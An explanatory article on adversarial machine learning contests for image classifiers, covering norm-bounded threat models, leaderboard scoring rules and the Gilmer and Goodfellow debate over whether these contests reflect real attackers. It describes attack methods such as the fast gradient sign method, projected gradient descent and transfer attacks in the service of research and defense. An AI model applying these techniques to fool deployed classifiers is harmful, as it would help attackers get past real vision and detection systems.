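# Whether adversarial machine learning contests steered research toward unrealistic norm-bounded threat models

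## Adversarial examples, norms and threat models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and what designers can do about it. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign pictures labels such as "panda" or "stop sign". From 2017 on, researchers ran contests and public leaderboards that scored these classifiers against attackers who could change each picture only slightly, within a limit set by a formula. Critics say that no real attacker obeys such a limit and that the contests pulled research toward it anyway. Supporters of the contests reply that without an exact limit, nobody could tell a working defense from a broken one. Following the dispute requires a few technical terms, one of which, "adversarial example", has two meanings.

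### The 2013 finding and the two definitions

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a gray image and three (red, green and blue) for a color one. Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a trained network labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every picture they tried. In their best-known demonstration, AlexNet, a prominent object-recognition network of the time, labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though each looked the same as the original to a person. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two of the 255 brightness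 steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise is much less effective. When the same team added so much of it to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. Designed changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. A picture altered to fool one network also often fooled another, even one trained on separate data. Researchers call an attack built on one model and used against another a transfer attack.

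Szegedy and colleagues named these altered pictures adversarial examples, using the term narrowly for an input that the model had handled correctly before a small change was made to it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines the term more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term and helped write both texts, had come to prefer the broad definition by the time of his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), in which he conceded that the field had no agreed definition. His example was a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose to confuse a vision model, which tagged the photograph only as "material". Under the broad definition, an adversarial example need not fool the model, so it makes sense to speak of a model's error rate on adversarial examples.

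*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrow sense, defining an adversarial example as a small perturbation of a real one. Anyone using this definition needs a way to specify how small the perturbation must be.

### Norms, epsilon and the norm ball

The usual way is to subtract the original picture from the altered one, value by value, and boil the resulting list of differences, δ, down to a single number. Lp norms are a family of formulas for doing this, with ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three versions in common use:

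- L0 counts how many pixels changed, however much each one changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). It can stay small when many values each move a little.
- L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. It puts no limit on how many values move.

Epsilon (ε) is the largest change to an input that the rules allow. All inputs within distance ε of a picture make up its norm ball, and a norm-bounded attack must stay inside that ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard that sets ε at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny color pictures in ten classes.

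A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. An L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to about 0.031. If all of them change by the full amount, the L2 size of the change is √3,072 × 0.031, or about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But that L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit, if the others stay the same. Each budget therefore allows some changes that the other rules out, and a defense against one does not automatically work against the other.

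If a row of 32 pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), sliding the pattern one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping around to the start, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person sees the same stripes, but every value has changed by 1, so the L∞ size of the shift is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the usual ε. The L2 distance is also the largest possible, at 55.4 for a 32×32 color picture of such stripes. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) make the same point with a six-pixel image in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, and add that, conversely, graying every pixel slightly is a small change in L∞. Stripes are an extreme case, but according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a one-pixel shift is a large change in any Lp norm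 for most ordinary pictures too.

The norms are therefore poor measures of what people notice. Carlini and Wagner were less critical, relying on earlier work suggesting that the norms approximate human perception reasonably well and conceding only that no distance measure matches it perfectly. A later behavioral study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that no pixel norm fits human perception of small changes, and neither do several more elaborate measures.

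Goodfellow thinks perception is the wrong test. In his account, the norm ball provides the right answer without a person having to label the attacker's version, because if a picture shows a cat, everything close enough to it also shows a cat. Ideally, ε would be as large as possible without changing the true class. He favors L∞ for image recognition for the same reason. Among handwritten digits (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s), the closest pair of different digits in L2 is a 4 and a 9 at distance 2.83, while a 4 with random noise added, still recognizably a 4, is 4.8 from the original. In L∞, the noisy 4 is only 0.3 from the original, closer than the nearest different digit at 0.76.

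### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Once the ball is fixed, the attack becomes an optimization problem. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a model with parameters θ gives little credence to the correct label y of picture x. The attacker wants to

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each of the 3,072 values, the gradient gives the direction in which a tiny nudge raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pushes every value by the full ε in its harmful direction at once:

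x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

With ε at 0.007, this made the network label a picture of a panda "gibbon". They explained that such tiny changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε at 8/255, εn is about 96, so the attack shifts the sum as much as moving 96 inputs of average weight from one end of their range to the other.

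A stronger version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the ball, the algorithm moves the picture back to the nearest point inside. For L∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this method, called projected gradient descent, as its main attack and started each run from a random point in the ball.

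Their defense, adversarial training, runs the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures, the procedure computes attacked versions against the model as it currently stands, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those versions. In symbols, training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average runs over the training data. The idea was not new. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks and cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with the multi-step one, because networks that had trained only on one-step attacks at large ε showed no resistance to the stronger kind.

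The standard score for such a defense is robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Computing it exactly is intractable in general (for norm balls the problem is NP-hard even with a single-layer network), so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the model still labels correctly. This gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. With the same norm ball for each attack, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty.

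A weak attack can overestimate a classifier's robustness by much more when a defense makes the gradient useless. In OpenAI's example, a classifier stops reporting probabilities and gives only its top label. A tiny change to a picture then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient carries no information and attacks that rely on it fail. Every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it, and an attacker can find such pictures by training a substitute model and transferring attacks from it. Researchers call this false robustness gradient masking.

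Robust models are also less accurate on clean pictures. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on them with normal training, about eight points above its adversarially trained version. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench gets 93.6% on clean pictures and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, while the best conventional model gets 99.5% on clean pictures. The 75.28% comes from a standard set of four attacks, a harsher test than the single attack behind the 45.8%.

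### Threat models

A norm ball limits how an attacker may change an image, but it doesn't specify the attacker's goals or knowledge. Security researchers specify all of these in a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, the claim made for a defense is either untestable or easy to refute. They list the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, uses much the same headings. Gilmer and colleagues add the order in which the attacker and defender move.

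An attacker may want to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular error (a targeted attack). Someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera into a secure building needs a targeted attack, because the system must misidentify them as a person with access rather than as a random stranger.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, meaning full knowledge of the model's internals, to black-box, meaning anything less. Goodfellow complains that "black-box" is ambiguous because papers differ in what they let the attacker do. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, separate attackers who may query the model and observe its outputs from those who may not and must rely on transfer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) distinguishes four levels (white, gray,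 black and no-box) and notes that most robustness evaluations assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks. The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works, and that only something easy to replace, such as a key, should be kept secret.

The order in which the attacker and defender commit to their methods can decide who wins. If the attacker commits first, the defender can train on samples of the attack and usually wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defense and design an adaptive attack, and Goodfellow calls this order the main reason the problem remains unsolved. White-box rules imply that the defender commits first. Spam filtering fits neither order well, because both sides keep changing their methods.

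The remaining part is the attacker's action space, the set of inputs the attacker is allowed to submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five kinds of action space and looked for a realistic case of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None that Gilmer and colleagues could find; the altered panda is a laboratory case |
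| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding television advertisement triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | A spammer composes an image from scratch to deliver an advertisement |
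| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing pirate has to get this particular match to viewers, who will put up with an odd border or a bad crop, whereas the spammer can use any advertisement that sells the product. The thief has fewer constraints than an attacker in what some later contests call an unrestricted attack, where the correct label of the input must still be clear to people.

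In a norm-bounded evaluation, the attacker starts with a test image and can change it to any image within a fixed distance ε. Gilmer and colleagues consider this closest to the setting where changes must be indistinguishable to a human, but they do not think it belongs there. The limit excludes changes that hardly anyone would notice, such as shifting the image by one pixel, and raising ε enough to allow them also allows changes that anyone would see.

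## How the contests and leaderboards worked

### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

In the summer of 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to break two networks that they had adversarially trained. *mnist challenge* (2017) used MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. *cifar10 challenge* (2017) had the same format with a limit of 8/255. Both are L∞ limits, and each equals the ε used in that network's training. The MNIST limit is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit but stays below 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point out that beyond 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly gray.

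An entry was a file with altered versions of all 10,000 test pictures. The organizers ran a script that checked every value against the limit and measured their network's accuracy on the file. The attack that lowered accuracy the most ranked first on a public leaderboard. At first, entrants had the training code and the architecture but not the weights (the parameters the network had learned), so they had to attack a substitute network and hope the altered pictures also fooled the original. The organizers also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, which let anyone check later that they had not swapped the network. They released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, then opened leaderboards for white-box attacks.

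On MNIST, the best transfer attack reduced accuracy to 92.76%, compared with 96.08% for the best standard attack the organizers had entered as a reference. With the weights public (the white-box setting), the organizers' strongest attack, which took 100 gradient steps from each of 50 random starting points, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Outside researchers lowered that to 88.00% over almost four years. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard listed no outside transfer attacks, and white-box accuracy had fallen from 47.04% to 44.71% by August 2018.

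The organizers said they wanted to clarify the state of the art on each data set, and they hoped later work on defenses would copy the format so that results would be easier to reproduce and compare. The norm ball came from the paper behind the challenges. Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee against a whole class of attacks, not just known ones, so they had to define the class exactly. They chose the L∞ ball because others had already studied it as a natural choice, and they called more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

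These challenges did not accept defenses. Each score applies to only one perturbation budget, and the MNIST network's accuracy falls sharply when perturbations are just larger than 0.3.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organized a larger contest for the 2017 meeting of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine-learning conference. Kurakin and colleagues explain that researchers who proposed a defense usually also chose the attacks to test it against, and a defense that passes may still fail against an attack they did not foresee. A mathematical proof could establish that a defense is robust, but deep networks are hard to analyze. They saw a competition as a useful intermediate step, less conclusive than a proof but closer to a real security situation than self-testing, because independent teams attack and defend, and both sides have a reason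 to win.

There were three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Teams submitted programs, not pictures, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. The pictures had to suit existing classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so that entrants could concentrate on the adversarial part of the problem. To keep anyone from tuning a program to familiar data, the organizers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public data set. They gave 1,000 to the entrants for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final, which ran as follows:

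1. The organizers split the secret pictures into 50 batches of 100. For each batch, they drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.
2. Each attack program received the batch and its ε. Targeted attacks also received a class to aim for with each picture. The program had 500 seconds to return altered pictures.
3. The evaluation system projected every returned picture into the L∞ ball around its original, so an attack gained nothing by exceeding the limit.
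4. Each defense program received the altered pictures and had to label them, again within 500 seconds per batch.
5. A correct label earned the defense a point. A wrong label earned a non-targeted attack a point, while a targeted attack scored only if the defense gave the chosen class.

Attackers could not query the defenses or see their code, so they had to rely on adversarial examples transferring from other models. Teams could test their programs in three optional development rounds between August and mid-September, before the October deadline.

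If A is the set of attacks, N the number of pictures, Iₖ the k-th picture and yₖ its correct label, the score of a defense d was

score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σ over a in A · Σ over k of [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. This is the average accuracy over all attacks. The organizers scored attacks in the same way, averaging over all defenses. After the contest they also computed a worst-case score for each defense, its accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most, but this had no effect on the ranking.

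The final drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. The two ways of scoring the defenses gave very different pictures:

| Rank | Defense | Average over all attacks | Against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
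| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline from the organizers | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The 24th-place entry had the best worst-case score. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a model can achieve high average accuracy and still be vulnerable to an adversary who finds the right examples.

The ranking missed this because each attack had so little effect on a defense's score. The published point totals imply that 145 attacks counted toward each score, so a single attack could lower it by at most 1/145, or 0.7 percentage points, even if it fooled the defense on every picture. The attack that left the winner with 11.8% accuracy lowered its score by only 0.6 points. At least 54 of the 145 must have been targeted attacks, because only 91 teams entered non-targeted ones, and Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker. A team therefore did best by resisting typical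 attacks and had almost nothing to gain from fixing a weakness that only one opponent had found, even though a real attacker would exploit that weakness.

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won with a defense that suited this rule. The team trained a denoiser, a network that estimates the perturbation so that the program can subtract it before classifying the picture. They trained it on 20,000 ImageNet pictures that they had altered with one-step and multi-step gradient attacks on many different models. Other entrants were likely to submit attacks of this kind.

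The organizers' baseline suggests how much scores depended on what attackers could see. It came from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), who in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* train a network partly on attacks computed against other, fixed networks. In the first development round, when attackers did not have the model, it came first of 70 entries with an average of 95.3%. The team then published it, and in the final it averaged 77.3%, and only 1.9% against the worst attack. Publication may not explain the whole drop, since the attacks had improved and the final used different pictures. Even so, most of the top final entries built on the published model. Moraes only added a random perturbation to each picture before passing it to the model, which raised the worst-case score from 1.9% to 53.6%. Attackers could study the published model, but the rules gave them no way to study or query Moraes's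 entry.

Tramèr and colleagues also mention that the organizers deliberately chose easy pictures. Their model labeled 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly, compared with about 80% of ImageNet's test pictures. The attacks therefore caused most of the errors in the contest, but the accuracies are not comparable with ordinary ImageNet results.

Attacks were scored on their average success across defenses, so attackers mainly needed examples that transferred between models. TSAIL also won both attack tracks. Its non-targeted attack took ten gradient steps against eight models at once and carried part of each step's direction into the next, a technique called momentum that kept the attack from overfitting to any one model. It fooled the defenses 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the one-step baseline, but only 13.6% of the time against the most resistant defense. The best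 targeted attack produced the chosen label in 40.2% of cases, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defense.

### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

A group from Google Brain, the University of Tübingen and two other universities designed the next year's contest partly in response to these rules. In their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that defending against generic transferred attacks is much simpler than defending against attacks made for a specific model. As in cryptography, they argued, the real test of a system is whether it survives people who set out to break it. But they thought that giving attackers the gradients, as one of their earlier benchmarks did, was unrealistic as a security scenario and of little use because defenders can easily mask gradients.

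The contest gave attacks partial access to the model. For each picture, an attack could send the model up to 1,000 inputs of its choice and see the label assigned to each, but no probabilities or gradients. The proposal linked the tracks to practical dangers, such as a vision system that misses a stop sign or reads a $10 check as one for $1,000,000.

There was no ε. An attack looked for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would fool the model, and a defense tried to make that smallest change as large as possible. With A₅ for the five best attacks and ŝₐ for the altered version of picture s that attack a found against model m, the model's score was

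score(m) = median over s of [ min over a in A₅ of ‖s − ŝₐ‖₂ ].

Because the score used the minimum, only the most successful attack on each picture counted, so a defense could no longer make up for a poor result against one attack with good results against many weak ones. The organizers scored attacks by the median size of their changes across all pictures and the five best models, with smaller changes scoring better. They chose the median to limit the influence of outliers, but it also meant that a model could be easy to fool on almost half the pictures and still score well if it held up on the rest.

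Limiting the opponents to five saved computing time. In the organizers' example, running 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 pictures with 1,000 queries each would take up to 925 days on one graphics processor. Elimination rounds reduced that to at most 82 days. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, which has pictures of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes, because full ImageNet would have required too much computing power for many entrants and even people often struggle to recognize CIFAR-10 pictures.

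Several rules prevented tricks. A classifier had to give the same label every time it was given the same picture, and it could not store earlier pictures, since it could otherwise use a stored original to recognize an attacked copy. If a model failed to classify a legitimate picture, the attacker got the credit. If an attack failed, the system recorded a uniformly gray picture in its place. Teams had to publish their code to qualify for the final. The prizes were cloud-computing credits.

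Without a cap on the distance from the original image, an attack could also return an image that was not an adversarial example in any useful sense. When one team's targeted attack could not find a small change, it returned an ordinary training image of the target class. This met the rule that the model must give the chosen label, but the distance was large.

The defense track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. The final report, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), says that fooling the winning defenses took larger changes to the images than fooling the baseline models did. With 1,000 queries, the winning attacks came much closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the baseline attacks had. But when the organizers gave attackers full access to the defenses after the contest, only a small part of the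 defenses' advantage remained. All three winning defenses used forms of adversarial training.

The report also shows what the distances look like. The smallest changes that fooled the winning defenses were clearly visible in pictures of a lighthouse and a bus, though not enough to mislead a person. In a picture of a parking meter, the change was still hard to see.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues observe that both contests ended on a fixed date and so could identify only the best defenses at the time. In 2020 they started a leaderboard with no deadline, because more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared and it was often unclear which defenses worked and which had only been tested against weak attacks.

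RobustBench ranks models separately for L∞ and L2 attacks and assumes the attacker has white-box access. Besides the CIFAR-10 budgets, it sets an L∞ budget of ε = 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier work, which had chosen them so that perturbations would not change an image's true label. Another ranking reports average accuracy under ordinary image corruptions such as fog, with no attacker.

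To enter, a classifier must meet three technical conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general.
- It must be deterministic, with no random step between picture and label.
- It must not run an optimization procedure while classifying a picture.

The entrant must also supply a public paper and give the maintainers the trained model. The maintainers will temporarily list an entry without the trained model, but they mark its result as unverified.

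Defenses that break the three conditions often just mask gradients. Each needs its own adaptive attack to be tested properly, which is slow and hard to standardize. Croce and colleagues therefore restricted the leaderboard to keep its scores reliable. They acknowledge that this may bias the ranking and say they will relax the conditions once reliable standard tests exist. The conditions also exclude some defenses that work, since randomness can help produce provable guarantees. They would have excluded the 2017 runner-up, which resized and padded pictures at random, and Moraes's entry.

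The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximize. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model mislabel, so an image counts toward a model's score only if the model labels it correctly under all four. This is stricter than the worst-case score from 2017, which used the most damaging attack for the whole set of images instead of the most damaging one for each image.

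Defenders can adapt to a fixed test, so the maintainers also accept results from outside attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have run, because Square Attack uses less information about the model and should not find much that they missed. The defense that prompted the warning had a published accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

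Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. They do not present the norm ball as a model of real attackers. On their software page, they justify continued interest in Lp robustness mainly by its other uses, including transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task), interpretability and better generalization.

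| Contest | Bound | Attacker's access | Scoring rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, 2017 | L∞: 0.3 and 8/255 | Code and architecture, later the weights | Accuracy of one fixed network under each attack | All other defenses and budgets |
| NIPS 2017 | L∞: 4, 8, 12 or 16 over 255 | None to the entries; transfer only | Average over all opponents | Attackers who can probe their target; the worst case |
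| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | No cap; L2 distance is the score | Labels for 1,000 queries per picture | Median of the smallest successful changes | White-box attackers; weakness on up to half the pictures |
| RobustBench, 2020 on | L∞: 8/255 or 4/255; L2: 0.5 | Full white-box | Share of pictures that withstand every attack | Randomized defenses and others that need custom attacks |

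## The case that the contests rewarded an artificial game

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, four researchers from Google Brain and one from Princeton, published the fullest version of the critique. They directed it at papers that propose defenses against small changes to correctly handled inputs and claim that this makes systems more secure. They exempted papers with other motives, such as better generalization. Their argument has five steps:

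1. Researchers who claim to improve security should study attacks that someone has a reason to attempt, and should be able to name at least one real case.
2. The defense papers nearly all study the same game, in which the attacker must stay inside a norm ball around a given input.
3. None of the real cases that these papers mention fits the game.
4. Defenses that do well in the game often make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which helps attackers who ignore its rules.
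5. Doing well in the game has not made models resistant to other kinds of attack. (In the authors' own test, the network from the MNIST challenge failed completely once they could repaint the background.)

They conclude that unless researchers know what attackers can do, greater robustness of this kind has no clear relationship to security.

### One set of rules in more than fifty papers

Many of the papers never stated their rules, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from how each paper tested its defense. They found the same norm-bounded rules in well over fifty papers, with a random input from the data as the starting point. The usual score is the model's average error rate on these random pictures under worst-case perturbations. But attackers who can choose their picture will choose one that the model handles badly, so this average is a poor measure of their chances of success.

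Gilmer and colleagues were also troubled that so many papers relied on a single score that is very hard to compute. Other researchers had already shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than their inventors reported. Some papers showed a warning sign they call hardness inversion, where a defense appears to hold up better against a stronger attacker. A white-box attacker, who knows the model's internals, can always ignore that knowledge, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one must have missed some of the model's errors.

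They did not object to norms as such. They exempted an early paper on spam detection because it gave a realistic reason for limiting the number of changes an attacker could make. As an example of good practice, they cited a filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed in 2006 to catch spammers who deliberately misspelled telltale words. Spammers could still get past the filter in other ways, but it countered a tactic they were using at the time.

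### Attackers with no need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that an attacker could profitably attack only with changes no person would notice, and found none. Attackers may well prefer a subtle change, since it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone catches it. But if no subtle change works, they can make an obvious one or start from a different input.

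The defense papers did mention practical dangers, usually briefly. The most common was a self-driving car that fails to recognize a stop sign because someone has altered it slightly. But an attacker who wants cars to crash at an intersection could use stickers, scratches or any other defacement, and the altered signs that researchers had built were far from subtle. Designing an altered sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not fool the model in a real car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Stop signs also blow down in the wind or go missing, pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, and no detector recognizes every intact sign. Car makers therefore already need control systems that stay safe when the detector is wrong. Given such a system, Gilmer and colleagues see no obvious benefit in a detector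 that resists tiny perturbations but misses more ordinary signs.

Malware detection looks like a more promising setting for norm bounds because the attackers certainly exist, but they have no reason to obey the bound that some defenses assume. Some detectors convert a program into a list of features and feed the list to a neural network. At least two papers defended such detectors against an attacker who could change only a limited number of features, which is an L0 limit. Malware authors do not start from a random malicious program in the defender's data, and they have no reason to care how many of the defender's features they change. Their program only has to run and do its damage. A vast number of rewrites meet that condition, and sophisticated authors already write viruses that encrypt their contents and randomize the code that decrypts them. Companies often deploy statistical detectors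 on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them, and use them to catch known malware from less sophisticated attackers or to route samples to the right experts. A limit on changes could still make sense if some features were hard to alter, but it would have to reflect how hard each one is to alter.

The other three examples involve people as well as machines:

- **Face recognition.** To get past a guarded entrance as someone else, an attacker could wear specially designed glasses that fool the camera. A good prosthetic disguise would fool both the camera and the guard.
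- **License plates.** A driver could alter a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the pictures. A clear spray that overexposes any photograph of the plate also works against human reviewers.
- **Checks.** An attacker could alter a check so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the check with the transaction will reverse it, so traditional forgery may be more attractive.

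When Brendel and colleagues proposed the 2018 contest, they used two of these examples, the stop sign and the check.

Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, and five people's failure to find a case does not prove that none exists. But they asked for only one, and researchers had published dozens of papers that gave them good reason to supply it.

### The test set attack

The simplest way to fool a classifier is to submit unmodified images until it gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Goodfellow adds in his lecture that a real attacker can then send the same image every time. Every defense that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was vulnerable because it made some mistakes on its test set, and many made more than an undefended model would.

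The two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues have clean accuracies of 87.3% (robust) and 95.2% (normal), so an attacker needs on average about 8 random pictures to find a mistake in the robust network and about 21 in the normal one. With ten pictures, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.873¹⁰, or 74%, for the robust network and 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or 39%, for the normal one. The robust network's disadvantage is larger with Bunzel's 2026 figures (93.6% and 99.5%), at about 16 pictures against 200.

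The attack also works outside the laboratory. Gilmer and colleagues found Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The users did it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, presumably without any special expertise.

Some attackers cannot use this method. The boxing pirate has to broadcast one particular match, and someone who needs a specific wrong label may have to search for a long time. The attack is a real threat only where any mistake is enough and the attacker gets many attempts. These conditions are fairly common, though, and the norm-bounded rules already count any mistake as a success.

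### Goodfellow's dissent and the break-even rate

Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with part of this in a section under his own name. The other four argued that a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack, and that researchers should treat any rise in test error as a loss of security. Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. Security depends more on how easily an attacker can find an error, whether it also fools other models and whether it can be repeated. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces just one altered version of each picture. Together these versions take up no volume, yet most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability.

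Goodfellow also thought that the ordinary test set was a poor guide to real use. It is usually too optimistic to assume that there is never an attacker and too pessimistic to assume that there always is one. He therefore proposed choosing between models by estimating what share of inputs will come from an attacker. Call this share p. If a model classifies a share c of clean inputs and a share r of attacked inputs correctly, its overall accuracy is

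(1 − p) · c + p · r.

Let Δc be the clean accuracy that a robust model gives up compared with an undefended one, and Δr the accuracy under attack that it gains. The robust model is better when p · Δr is larger than (1 − p) · Δc, which happens once p exceeds

p* = Δc / (Δc + Δr).

His example came from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, and used ImageNet. A network's logits are the raw scores it gives to each class before it converts them to probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network on each picture together with an attacked version and penalizes it when the two sets of logits differ. Under targeted white-box attacks with ε at 16/255, the resulting model classified 27.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended one. Δr was therefore 27.2 percentage points. Gilmer and colleagues give the break-even rate as 7.1%, which corresponds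 to a loss of about 2.08 points on clean pictures:

2.08 / (2.08 + 27.2) ≈ 0.071.

If 71 of every 1,000 pictures come from an attacker, the defense prevents about 19 errors on those pictures and causes about 19 errors on the other 929. Another defense in the comparison, adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures, was never the best choice, whatever share of the pictures came from an attacker.

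The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, Δr counts tenfold and the break-even rate falls to about 0.8%. A bank might accept that trade, while a photo-sorting app probably would not. The calculation also assumes that p is the same for both models, although Goodfellow notes that attackers may target the more vulnerable one more often. Finally, it assumes that attackers stay within the norm ball, which the rest of the paper disputes.

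The 2017 competition scored defenses only on attacked pictures, and RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under attack. In terms of the formula, both set p to 1, which Goodfellow considers too pessimistic for most real uses. A team could therefore improve its rank by giving up clean accuracy that most users would want to keep.

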